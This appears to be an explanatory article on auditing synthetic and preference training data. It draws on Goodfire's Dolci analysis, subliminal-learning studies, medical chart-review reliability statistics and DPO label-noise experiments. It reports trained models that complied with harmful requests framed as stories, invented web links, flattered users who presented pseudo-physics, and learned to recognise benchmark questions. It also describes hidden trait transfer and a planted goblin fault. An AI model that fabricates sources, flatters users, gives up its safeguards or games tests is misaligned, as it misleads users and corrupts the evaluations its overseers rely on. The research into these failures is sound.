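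Reviewers need a list of expected topics to notice which ones are missing, because they can't reject items that nobody wrote. If none of 200 random items involves a child, such items could still make up to 1.5% of the corpus by the rule of three, or 4,500 out of 300,000. Searching the full text would be a better way to check for them than reading more samples.

Developers know that uniform style is a fault, but still find it hard to remove. The research institute Ai2 built the preference dataset Dolci to train its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team combined pairs built by a simple heuristic, pairs labelled by a GPT judge and synthetic conversations, and tried to stop the data from favouring long answers. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained a Llama model on Dolci and found that it used more bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules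 and em dashes after the DPO stage than before it. No reviewer would reject an answer just for containing a table. When the researchers tried to suppress one of these habits during training, the others usually declined too, which suggests that the model had partly learned a general tendency to decorate its answers.

Patterns confined to one small topic are much harder to find, because a sample will contain too few examples to count.

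### Predicting what 260,000 pairs will teach

Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, used Dolci to test a way of finding such patterns before training. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of the work, describes Dolci as having about 260,000 preference pairs. The method uses a computer to read all of them and examine how a model represents each response internally, not only its words.

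The main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as refusals or Bible verses. The researchers ran both responses in every pair through a Llama model that had completed SFT but not DPO, and recorded which features were active. They grouped features that tend to occur together, then grouped pairs whose responses were about similar things, ignoring which response was labelled as preferred.

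The researchers then compared the two responses in each pair. Suppose a group of ten features relates to refusing. If two appear only in the preferred response and six only in the dispreferred one, the pair scores (2 − 6)/10 = −0.4. If the average score is −0.30 among pairs about crime fiction and 0.05 among all other pairs, the difference is −0.35, which predicts that DPO will make the model refuse less when the subject is crime fiction. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because preferred responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The researchers kept only differences that pointed the same way in both halves of the data.

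The researchers then trained the model and measured how its answers to prompts from Dolci had changed. The method's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation between groups of features (an R² of 0.9). A second version, which groups pairs by their prompts, reached only 0.58. That version found the strangest cases, so the 0.9 overstates how well the method predicts them. Goodfire's announcement gives only the higher figure.

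The most serious finding came from the more accurate version. Dolci contained pairs in which a request for something dangerous was presented as part of a story, and the preferred response complied while the dispreferred one refused. After DPO, models complied with harmful requests more often than before. A safety specialist who read one of these pairs would reject it, so the difficulty was in finding them.

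The cases from the prompt-based version are more varied:

- **Invented links.** When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more web links. The researchers checked them by hand and found that the model had made up almost all of them.
- **Flattery on pseudo-physics.** The trained model praised users who presented profound-sounding nonsense about physics, where the earlier version had answered neutrally. Its scores on general tests of flattery barely changed.
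- **Odd fan fiction.** One cluster of prompts asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the fish die from the smell. The preferred responses told the story in detail, the dispreferred ones declined, and after DPO the model wrote such stories with enthusiasm.

The method also found pairs that taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from, which makes later test results less reliable.

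A reviewer could easily accept individual pairs from these clusters. A story about dead fish is tasteless but harmless, and refusing to write one might seem prudish. A link looks helpful if the reviewer doesn't click on it. Reviewers can see what the model is likely to learn only when they look at many of these pairs together.

Reading random items would be a very slow way to find such a cluster. If it held 50 of the 260,000 pairs, an audit of 100 items would have about a 2% chance of including at least one of them, and less than a one in 5,000 chance of including two. Reviewers would have to read about 15,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. Many of the clusters that the prompt-based version found were larger, at around 0.1% of the data (260 pairs), but an audit of 100 items would still miss a cluster of that size 90% of the time.

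The faults were easier to find than to fix. The researchers tried removing examples, changing the prompts during training, altering the model's internal activity, and penalising the unwanted behaviour in the training reward. The penalty was the most consistent remedy for the loss of safeguards. It raised refusals of harmful requests in models of several sizes and kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Even the best method only partly reduced the links, flattery and fan fiction, and the reduction was statistically significant only for the links. DPO still increased fan fiction after the researchers filtered it out of the preference data. They then found a larger cluster of similar stories in the data for the earlier SFT stage. An auditor who checks only the preference pairs could miss the source of such a problem.

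The researchers also tested their interventions on faults they had planted. In one case, they rewrote the responses to 5% of prompts at both training stages to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. The interventions sharply reduced these mentions. So they can work when the fault is known and common, but an ordinary audit would have found this fault too, because a random sample of 60 items has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of the corpus.

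Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the technique into Silico, a platform it sells to model developers. Ai2 (2026) confirms that open access to its data and intermediate models made the work possible, but its account relies on Goodfire's experiments. Outsiders can at least inspect the clusters in Goodfire's public viewer.

The method ranks differences between preferred and dispreferred responses, but an expert still has to decide whether each one is a fault. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model describe the clusters and then browsed examples by hand. An auditor with time to read 300 items could find far more kinds of fault by reading 30 from each of ten suspicious clusters than by reading 300 at random, but couldn't estimate the overall defect rate from that sample.

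### Traits that no reader can see

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to a related model through seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a typical setup in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and the student names the cat as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

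An expert could read all 10,000 lists and have no reason to reject any. The rejected fraction would be zero, with no sampling error, and the trait would still pass.

Researchers have offered partial explanations. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a model can't make some words more likely without also making certain unrelated ones more likely, so a teacher's liking for cats slightly changes which numbers it picks. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions, and that it disappeared when they excluded those tokens from training.

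Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile. It depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the rank. In the Qwen model they studied most closely, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and a Llama model showed no effect.

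The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The table shows how often the student model's answers contained the word "wolf" after training at rank 8 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The rate before training was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
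|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves almost every time when tested with that prompt, but almost never when tested with the Qwen prompt. A developer who used only the Qwen prompt for testing would have concluded that nothing had transferred to the student.

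These limits make subliminal learning less of a worry for developers who train all of a model's weights. They are less reassuring for developers who use LoRA and, as is natural, keep the same system prompt in training and in the finished product. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains them. Since reading the data can't help, the useful precautions are to record which model wrote each item and under what instructions, and to test the trained model under the prompts it will receive in use.

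Researchers can sometimes measure a trait inside a model instead of looking for it in the text. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for overconfidence, researchers average the model's activity over overconfident answers and subtract the average over neutral answers to the same prompts. The further an item's activity points in that direction, the more strongly the model associates the item with the trait. Bhalla and colleagues used such vectors to detect planted traits, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, and to limit how much of them the model learned. In a separate experiment, they used a similar method, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, to make a model more playful.

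An auditor could use the same scores to rank every item that an LLM judge has passed and send the highest-scoring ones to experts. But the planted traits were visible in the text, so success with them doesn't show that a persona vector would detect anything in a list of numbers. Developers also have to think of a trait before they can build a vector for it, and few would have thought of stories about dying fish.

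## Measuring and correcting the reviewers' own mistakes

The fraction of items rejected depends on the reviewers as well as the corpus. If 10% of items are defective, reviewers who catch half the defects and never reject a sound item will reject 5% of what they read. Reviewers who catch no defects but wrongly reject one sound item in 18 will also reject 5%. An auditor who knows only the rejection rate can't distinguish between these two groups of reviewers.

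Data-labelling teams measure reviewers' errors by having two people judge the same items and by mixing in items with known answers. Hospitals have audited patients' records in similar ways for decades, and their published results show how well these methods work.

### Two readers for each item

In double independent review, two people judge the same item without discussing it or seeing each other's verdict. An auditor who can't do this for the whole sample can do it for a random part. Reviewers also shouldn't know anything else that might influence them, such as which generator wrote the item or whether a colleague has already rejected it. In *Inter-rater reliability of data elements from a prototype* (Reeves, Mullard and Wehner, 2008), a nurse re-read charts that hospital staff had already summarised for a stroke registry. The staff didn't know how the charts would be chosen or when the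 nurse would come, so they couldn't take extra care over those charts.

The auditor then needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Under adjudication, a third person decides the items the first two disagree on. The rule affects the reviewers' combined sensitivity (the share of defective items they reject) and specificity (the share of sound items they accept). The table assumes that each person has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, that their mistakes are independent, and that 5% of the corpus is defective.

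| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected rejected fraction | Share of rejected items that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 95% | 8.8% | 46% |
| Two reviewers, reject if either does | 96% | 90.3% | 14.1% | 34% |
| Two reviewers, reject only if both do | 64% | 99.8% | 3.4% | 93% |
| Two reviewers, third person decides disagreements | 89.6% | 99.3% | 5.2% | 87% |

Adjudication does well here and adds fairly little work, because the third person reads only about one item in nine. But an adjudicator never sees a defect that both reviewers missed. Both reviewers miss 4% of defects if their mistakes are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same ones.

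Some teams settle disagreements by discussion instead. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently re-reviewed 35 hospital records and agreed with the original verdict on 30. After an in-depth review, agreement rose to all 35. The reviewers had resolved their differences, but not necessarily correctly. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* that a dominant person or a wish to conform can sway group reviews. An auditor should therefore keep the verdicts from before the discussion, since only those show how reliable the reviewers were.

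### Kappa when defects are rare

Two reviewers who accept almost everything will agree almost all the time, even if they never reject the same item. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each reject 5 of 100 items, including 2 that both reject. They agree on those 2 and on the 92 that both accept, or 94 items in total. If they had rejected items at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37. If each had rejected 50 items and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88.

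The low kappa is a real warning, because the reviewers both rejected only 2 of the 8 items that at least one of them rejected. It is also very unstable, since it would be 0.58 with 3 shared rejections and 0.16 with 1.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined 30,121 hospital records from New York State. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) compares two rounds of review at two hospitals. The rounds agreed on 89% of records about whether medical care had injured the patient, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed on 93% about whether there had been negligence, but kappa was only 0.24. One would expect these figures if each round found negligence in about 5% of the records, and fewer than a third of the cases found in one round were also found in the other.

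*Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* (Injeyan, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports a more extreme case. Three auditors agreed 94% of the time on whether a clinician had verified the progress notes, but kappa was slightly below zero. Reeves and colleagues considered data unsuitable for kappa if the share of charts both raters marked yes and the share both marked no differed by more than 90 percentage points. The example with 100 items is exactly at that limit (2% against 92%), so many audits of fairly clean data would exceed it.

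Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items the reviewers reject. In the example it is 9.5% instead of 90.5%, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.93. AC1 is more stable than kappa, but it can hide a serious failure. If the two reviewers had rejected none of the same items, AC1 would still be 0.89, while kappa would be −0.05.

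An auditor of rare defects should publish how many items both reviewers rejected, how many only one rejected, and how many both accepted. Readers can use these counts to compute any agreement coefficient and to see whether the reviewers ever found the same defect.

### Shared blind spots

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that 10% of a corpus is defective. Half the defects are obvious, and the other half look acceptable under an outdated guideline that every reviewer learned in training. All the reviewers will reject the same 5% of items, so their kappa will be 1 even though they missed half the defects.

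With several reviewers, an auditor can estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. The usual method is Dawid-Skene estimation, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It starts with a rough guess about each item, such as the majority verdict, and estimates how often each reviewer disagrees with that guess. It then recalculates the probability that each item is defective, giving more weight to the reviewers who look more reliable. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

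Accounting for each reviewer's error rates can overturn a majority vote. Suppose that 5% of items are defective, that one careful reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and that two others each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. If the careful reviewer accepts an item and the other two reject it, the probability that it is defective is 16%. If only the careful reviewer rejects it, the probability is 32%.

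Two reviewers aren't enough for this. Their verdicts give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns, which are the defect rate and two error rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough. The basic model also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, given the item's true state. That assumption fails in the example of the outdated guideline, where the model would estimate a defect rate of 5% and error rates of zero for every reviewer.

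Medical researchers have used related models. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania used Bayesian statistics to combine physicians' judgements and allow for their errors (*Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, 2007). Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues estimated that 8.4% of deaths belonged to a possibly preventable group (*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, 2017). A single reviewer had a 50% chance of rating a death in that group below 25 on a 100-point scale of preventability, so someone who relied on one review would often dismiss such a death.

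### Gold items

To detect a blind spot that all the reviewers share, an auditor needs evidence from outside the panel. Gold items can provide it because their correct verdicts are already known. An auditor can make a defective gold item by adding an error to a sound answer, such as changing the maximum temperature for vaccine storage from 8°C to 10°C. To make a sound gold item, someone has to check every claim in an answer against a reliable reference. The share of defective gold items that reviewers reject estimates their sensitivity, and the share of sound ones they accept estimates their specificity.

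A small set of gold items gives only a rough estimate of reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 planted defects, their estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of defect the auditor planted. Reviewers who spot wrong temperatures may overlook a missing warning, and the gold items won't include defects that nobody on the team has thought of.

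Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise gold items or meet them in a separate batch. If half the items in a test batch are defective but only 2% of the corpus is, reviewers may behave differently in the two, as people do in visual search. Items on which earlier reviewers agreed tend to be easy, so a panel that scores 95% on a gold set built from them could do much worse on the rest.

Griffey and colleagues quote two studies in which reviewers had to pass a test before they began. In one, reviewers had to reach a kappa of 0.8 with a member of the research team and repeat the test after two weeks. In the other, they had to detect 80% of the adverse events in test batches. The second test is closer to what an auditor of training data needs, because a reviewer can reach a high kappa by copying the researcher's mistakes.

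### From rejected fraction to defect rate

With estimates of sensitivity and specificity, an auditor can correct the rejected fraction. If a share p of the corpus is defective, reviewers will on average reject a fraction f made up of caught defects and false alarms:

f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

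true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The clinician who read 60 items for MeditronFO rejected 10, or 16.7%. If they caught only half the defects and accepted 98% of sound items, the corrected defect rate is (0.167 − 0.02)/0.48, or 31%. If they caught 90% of defects but accepted only 90% of sound items, it is (0.167 − 0.10)/0.80, or 8%. Both pairs of error rates are plausible for a specialist, and a single reading can't show which is closer. Sampling error from using only 60 items adds to this uncertainty.

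Gold items narrow the possibilities, but the auditor has to include their uncertainty in the interval. An approximate standard error for the corrected rate is:

√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of audited items, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of sound and defective gold items.

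Suppose that reviewers reject 50 of 300 items, again 16.7%, and judge 45 of 50 sound gold items and 45 of 50 defective ones correctly. The corrected rate is 8.3%. If the auditor treated the two error rates as exact, the 95% interval would run from 3% to 14%. Once it includes the uncertainty in the gold results, it runs from zero to 19%. (The formula gives a lower limit below zero, which the auditor would report as zero.)

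About three quarters of the variance in this example comes from the 50 sound gold items, and less than 1% comes from the 50 defective ones. Reading more of the corpus would help little, since the margin would still be nearly ten percentage points even if the reviewers read all of it. When defects are uncommon, an auditor who wants a better estimate should usually start by adding sound gold items rather than planted defects.

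### False alarms and a 1% defect rate

Suppose 1% of the corpus is defective and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The reviewer will correctly reject 0.8% of all items and wrongly reject 4.95%, for a total of 5.75%. In a corpus with no defects, the same reviewer would reject 5%. In a sample of 500, that means about 29 rejections from the defective corpus and 25 from the clean one, and chance commonly moves the count by five in either direction.

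To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two corpora, an auditor would have to review about 5,500 items, even if they knew the specificity exactly. If the specificity were really 94%, a perfect corpus would appear to have a defect rate of 1.3%. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 sound gold items, far more than most experts have time to read. In practice, single review at this specificity can't measure a 1% defect rate.

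The correction can also give an impossible answer. If reviewers reject four of 200 items and the auditor assumes a specificity of 95%, the estimated defect rate is −4%. The assumed specificity is probably too low, because reviewers with that specificity would reject four or fewer of 200 items only about 3% of the time, even if every item was sound. A low rejection rate therefore limits how high the reviewers' false alarm rate is likely to be, but it gives little information about how many defects they missed.

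A second reading of the rejected items can greatly reduce false alarms. If an item counts as defective only when two reviewers independently reject it, and their false alarms are unrelated, specificity rises from 95% to 99.75%. Distinguishing a 1% defect rate from zero then takes about 760 items. The second reviewer needs to read only the 40 or so that the first rejected, plus some accepted ones so that the second reviewer doesn't expect to reject everything. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers wrongly reject the same items, perhaps because both dislike a certain tone. When a rejection depends on a fact, looking it up is better than asking for another opinion.

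### Screening by nurses, judgement by physicians

Hospitals face the same shortage of expert time. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* is a systematic review of eight studies covering 74,485 patient records. In all eight, nurses first screened each record for signs of trouble, such as an unplanned readmission, and physicians then read the records the nurses had flagged.

In the Harvard study, nurses and medical-records analysts screened 30,195 records and flagged 7,817, about a quarter. Two physicians independently reviewed nearly all of the flagged records, and a supervising physician resolved disagreements. The physicians identified 1,278 injuries caused by medical care and attributed 306 of them to negligence. To test the first stage, supervisors rescreened 1% of all the records and treated their own result as correct. By that standard, the original screening had a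 sensitivity of 89%. This figure mainly measures how consistently the staff applied the screening criteria, since rescreening can't detect injuries that met none of the criteria.

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, ran a more demanding test at a Dutch hospital. They took 100 records of patients who had died, 50 that nurses had flagged in routine screening and 50 that they hadn't. The same team of nurses screened all 100 again under new identification numbers, so that they couldn't look up the earlier results. A committee of specialists then read every record.

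The second screening flagged 20 of the 50 records that the first, routine screening had passed. The specialists found adverse events in five of those 20, and in two more records that neither screening had flagged. Klein and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 58%, but the 92% seems to describe the second screening, because the routine one missed seven events in just 50 records. Their interval for sensitivity, 90% to 94%, is much too narrow. The specialists found only 35 adverse events, and a Wilson interval for catching 33 of them runs from 81% to 98%.

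An LLM judge that screens synthetic items needs the same kind of test, with specialists reading some of the items it passed.

### Checklists and overall judgement

Griffey and colleagues distinguish implicit review, in which reviewers apply their own standards, from explicit review, in which they apply written rules. For alignment data, an implicit question might be "Would you want a model to imitate this answer?" An explicit question might be "Does the answer give a storage temperature outside 2°C to 8°C?"

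People agree more on specific, observable points. In the study by Injeyan and colleagues, three auditors checked 24 patient files at a chiropractic college against a list of 61 points. The kappa between auditors was 0.59 for points the researchers classed as objective, such as whether a patient had signed a form, and 0.44 for subjective ones, such as whether a history was complete. Each auditor also rechecked eight files about three weeks later, and the kappa with their own earlier answers was 0.75 for objective points and 0.63 for subjective ones. Some of the disagreement between auditors therefore comes from individual inconsistency, which an audit can measure by repeating a few items unannounced.

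A checklist can make it easier for auditors to agree by leaving out the difficult judgement. In *Developing and testing a nursing home end-of-life care chart audit tool* (2018), Thompson, McClement and colleagues asked two auditors to record whether care had taken place, not whether it was good. The auditors agreed on 61% to 100% of charts, depending on the question. They still struggled when they had to guess what a note meant, for example whether a strong painkiller given "for comfort" was evidence of pain. The researchers acknowledge that whoever receives the results must judge whether the care was acceptable.

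A checklist also misses any fault its writers didn't foresee. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to record an overall verdict before working through the checklist. If a specialist dislikes an item that passes the checklist, the checklist may need a new criterion.

### Re-reading and calibration

In the stroke-registry audit, Reeves and colleagues chose eight admissions from each of 15 hospitals. They chose this number for practical reasons and because 120 charts were enough to measure agreement across the registry. Three cases were not strokes and 13 charts were missing, which left 104. The audit could compare the nurse with hospital staff as a group, but it was too small to show which hospitals were careless.

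Agreement varied widely between questions. Kappa was 0.98 for the patient's sex, 0.30 for whether anyone had consulted the stroke team, and zero for who had supplied the time of onset, which the registry recorded for 38 patients with a precise time. The published figures imply that the nurse found no source documented in 28 of those 38 charts, whereas the hospital staff had entered a source for every one. Disagreement entirely in one direction suggests that the two sides were following different rules, or that the staff knew things that weren't in the chart. A clearer definition might fix that, but reading more charts wouldn't.

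The second reader can also be wrong. If one reviewer rejects 12% of a set of items and another rejects 3% of the same set, the auditor should look at the items before deciding which reviewer to retrain.

Regular meetings may help reviewers apply the same rules. *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits* (Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues, 2020) studied physicians, nurses and physiotherapists who audited records at a public hospital in São Paulo. At training meetings, everyone voted on charts, then discussed the disagreements. Over four rounds covering 239 records, the reviewers fully agreed on 71.2% of the points they checked. The odds of agreement rose by 17% per round, and were 27% lower when at least one reviewer had missed the review meeting.

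That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and people who skip meetings may differ in other ways. Agreement was also higher on points that most records satisfied, partly because two people who nearly always answer "adequate" will nearly always agree. Percentage agreement and AC1 changed similarly over time, so AC1, the more complicated statistic, added little.

### Preventable deaths and the choice of reviewer

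The hardest judgement in chart review is whether better care would have prevented a harm. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports a kappa of 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.32 for whether it was preventable. When a different reviewer made the second judgement of preventability, kappa was 0.03, close to the 0 expected by chance.

In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year, based partly on the Harvard study. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer challenged such figures in a 2001 paper subtitled "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". Physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the physicians judged that optimal care could have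 prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. When one reviewer blamed an error, most of the others disagreed. Hayward and Hofer also estimated that, with optimal care, 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good condition. The estimates for the same deaths differed by a factor of about 45, depending on the question and on how the researchers combined the answers.

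Leape, a co-author of the Harvard study, criticized the paper in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). Leape pointed out that only 62 of the deaths had more than one review, that the veterans weren't a representative sample, and that the 0.5% came from a group of about seven patients. Leape also suspected bias, because by 2001 many physicians resented the published death tolls and may have wanted to find fewer errors. The objections to the sample are strong, but they don't explain why physicians disagreed about the same patient. The suspected bias would support the claim that results depend on who does the reviewing. A developer's own staff may feel similar pressure when a launch depends on their verdicts.

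Adding reviewers improves reliability only slowly. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and Te, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and estimated that eight or more clinicians would have to review each case to judge reliably whether a death was preventable. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, if a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.33, the average of eight reviewers has a reliability of 0.80. Few developers could pay eight specialists to read each of 300 items. Developers who only want the overall defect rate don't need to, because the Rogan-Gladen correction works without reliable judgements of individual items. But it does require an independent way to know which gold items are defective, and nobody has one for preventable deaths.

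### What to report

SESAME, the guideline by Griffey and colleagues, is a 44-item checklist for studies of adverse events and medical errors. Researchers using it report how they chose and trained reviewers, what standard the reviewers had to meet, whether they worked alone, how long they could spend on each record, how the team measured agreement and where it departed from its plan. The checklist doesn't prescribe one method of review. Such details are often missing from published studies. Griffey and colleagues cite a review of studies that used the Global Trigger Tool, a popular screening method. In that review, 23% of the studies didn't describe their procedure at all, and only 27% followed the recommended two-stage procedure.

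A developer could adopt most of these items unchanged, with a reading-time limit per answer instead of per patient record. A change of method can still introduce errors even when it is reported. One hospital group that Griffey and colleagues quote switched from two reviewers per record to one. Serious harms made up 40% of detected harms before the change and 49% after it, which the group took as a sign that detection hadn't suffered. But the share would also rise if a single reviewer missed more of the minor harms.

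### Items with no patient behind them

If reviewers of a medical chart doubt that a drug caused kidney damage, they can look for later blood tests, other hospitals' records or the patient's recovery after stopping the drug. The events in a synthetic item are invented, so reviewers have no further evidence to look for. They can't learn whether the pharmacy technician's vaccines had spoiled or whether the inspector accepted the note.

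This matters less for questions of fact and for the developer's own rules, which reviewers can look up. Synthetic data also has two advantages over hospital charts. All reviewers see the complete text, whereas hospital staff may remember details that were never recorded in the chart. An auditor can also plant an error in a copy of an item without harming anyone.

Other verdicts have no outside standard. Judging whether an answer was too cautious, or whether it respected a patient's wish to stop treatment, is more like judging whether a death was preventable than whether an injury occurred. The auditor can still have a panel label gold items here, but a reviewer's "sensitivity" then measures agreement with that panel. If the panel is wrong, its error will carry over into the rate corrected with the Rogan-Gladen formula. The closest thing to an outcome for such an item is how a model trained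 on it behaves.

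## How defective examples change the trained model

Defective items can affect training in different ways, but the rejected fraction counts them all equally. Scattered mistakes mostly weaken what a model learns, while mistakes that share a pattern can teach the model that pattern. Two corpora with the same rejected fraction can therefore produce very different models. The difference is easiest to calculate for preference pairs.

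### Scattered and concentrated label errors

Suppose that careful experts would prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and that the pipeline flips each label with probability ε. The corpus marks A as preferred if the experts favour A and the pipeline leaves the label alone, which has probability (1 − ε)P. It also does so if they favour B and the pipeline flips the label, which has probability ε(1 − P). Adding the two gives the preference that the training data expresses:

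observed preference = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If the better answer is preferred with probability P = 0.90 and the pipeline flips 2% of labels at random, the observed preference is 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.884. The model therefore learns a slightly weaker version of the same preference. Flipping a fraction ε of labels at random multiplies the preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.96 for 2% flips, 0.8 for 10% and 0.2 for 40%. The labels still favor the better answer as long as fewer than half of them are flipped.

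Now suppose the flipped labels, still 2% of the corpus, all fall on questions about medication, which also make up 2% of the corpus. Every label in that cluster is wrong, so ε is 1 there and the observed preference is 0.10. A model trained on this data learns to prefer the worse answer as strongly as it should have preferred the better one. The next table shows cases between these extremes, with 2% of the whole corpus flipped in each row.

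| Part of the corpus that contains all the flips | Flip rate in that part | Observed preference there |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.884 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.74 |
| 4% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3% | 67% | 0.37 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.10 |

A random sample of 200 pairs from the corpus in any row would contain about four flipped pairs, so an auditor can't distinguish these corpora by the fraction of pairs rejected, but might be able to by the topics of those pairs. If all four concern medication, the auditor should suspect that the flipped pairs are clustered in that topic.

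*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and proves that the best solution to the ordinary DPO objective reproduces the observed preference, not the true one. This happens because DPO weights each pair's update by one minus the probability the model gives to that pair's label. Suppose that the right answer is obvious and 10% of labels are wrong. Once the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, each correct pair has a weight of 0.1, and each flipped pair has a weight of 0.9 in the opposite direction. Since there are nine correct pairs for every flipped one, the updates cancel and the model stops improving.

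The formula treats each cluster as if the model learned it separately. In practice, the model uses the same weights for every topic, so correct labels on other topics may weaken a reversal, or the reversed lesson may spread to those topics. Finding out which happens requires experiments.

### DPO with random flips

In the usual experiment, researchers flip a random share of the labels in a preference dataset, train a model on it with DPO, and measure how often a judge prefers that model's answers. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with a small Qwen model and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They compared each model with one trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means no loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their models with the model before DPO, on dialogue and summaries. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports win rates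 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Source and task | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, general instructions | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – |
| *TUR-DPO*, mathematics | 58.7% | 56.2% | 47.6% | 42.1% | – |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, dialogue (Llama) | 85.4% | – | 80.4% | – | 69.8% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, summaries (Llama) | 72.2% | – | 64.6% | – | 56.1% |

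The rows use different opponents, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Ordinary DPO gets steadily worse as random flips increase, but the effect of a few per cent would be hard to notice. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 10% flips lowered the score by about four points. If the decline is linear, 2% would lower it by less than one point, about as much as the results varied between training runs.

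A weak preference signal can still improve most of a model's answers. With 40% of the preferences flipped, the Llama model still beat its earlier version. By the formula, each preference had only a fifth of its original strength, but the model kept more than half of its lead on dialogue and about a quarter on summaries.

The data in the column without added flips already contains errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. If 25% of the original labels are wrong at random, the training signal is half as strong as it would be with correct labels, and flipping a random 20% of all labels reduces it to 30%. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding errors to an already imperfect dataset, and may not show what a developer would gain by removing the last few errors.

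Preferences about safety may withstand random errors better than other preferences do. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models, which score answers for reinforcement learning, after replacing some of their labels with random ones. With half the labels random, accuracy was still 87.8% on safety comparisons, compared with 63.6% on difficult chat comparisons. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. This result may not extend to a pipeline that misapplies a safety rule, because it makes the same error repeatedly.

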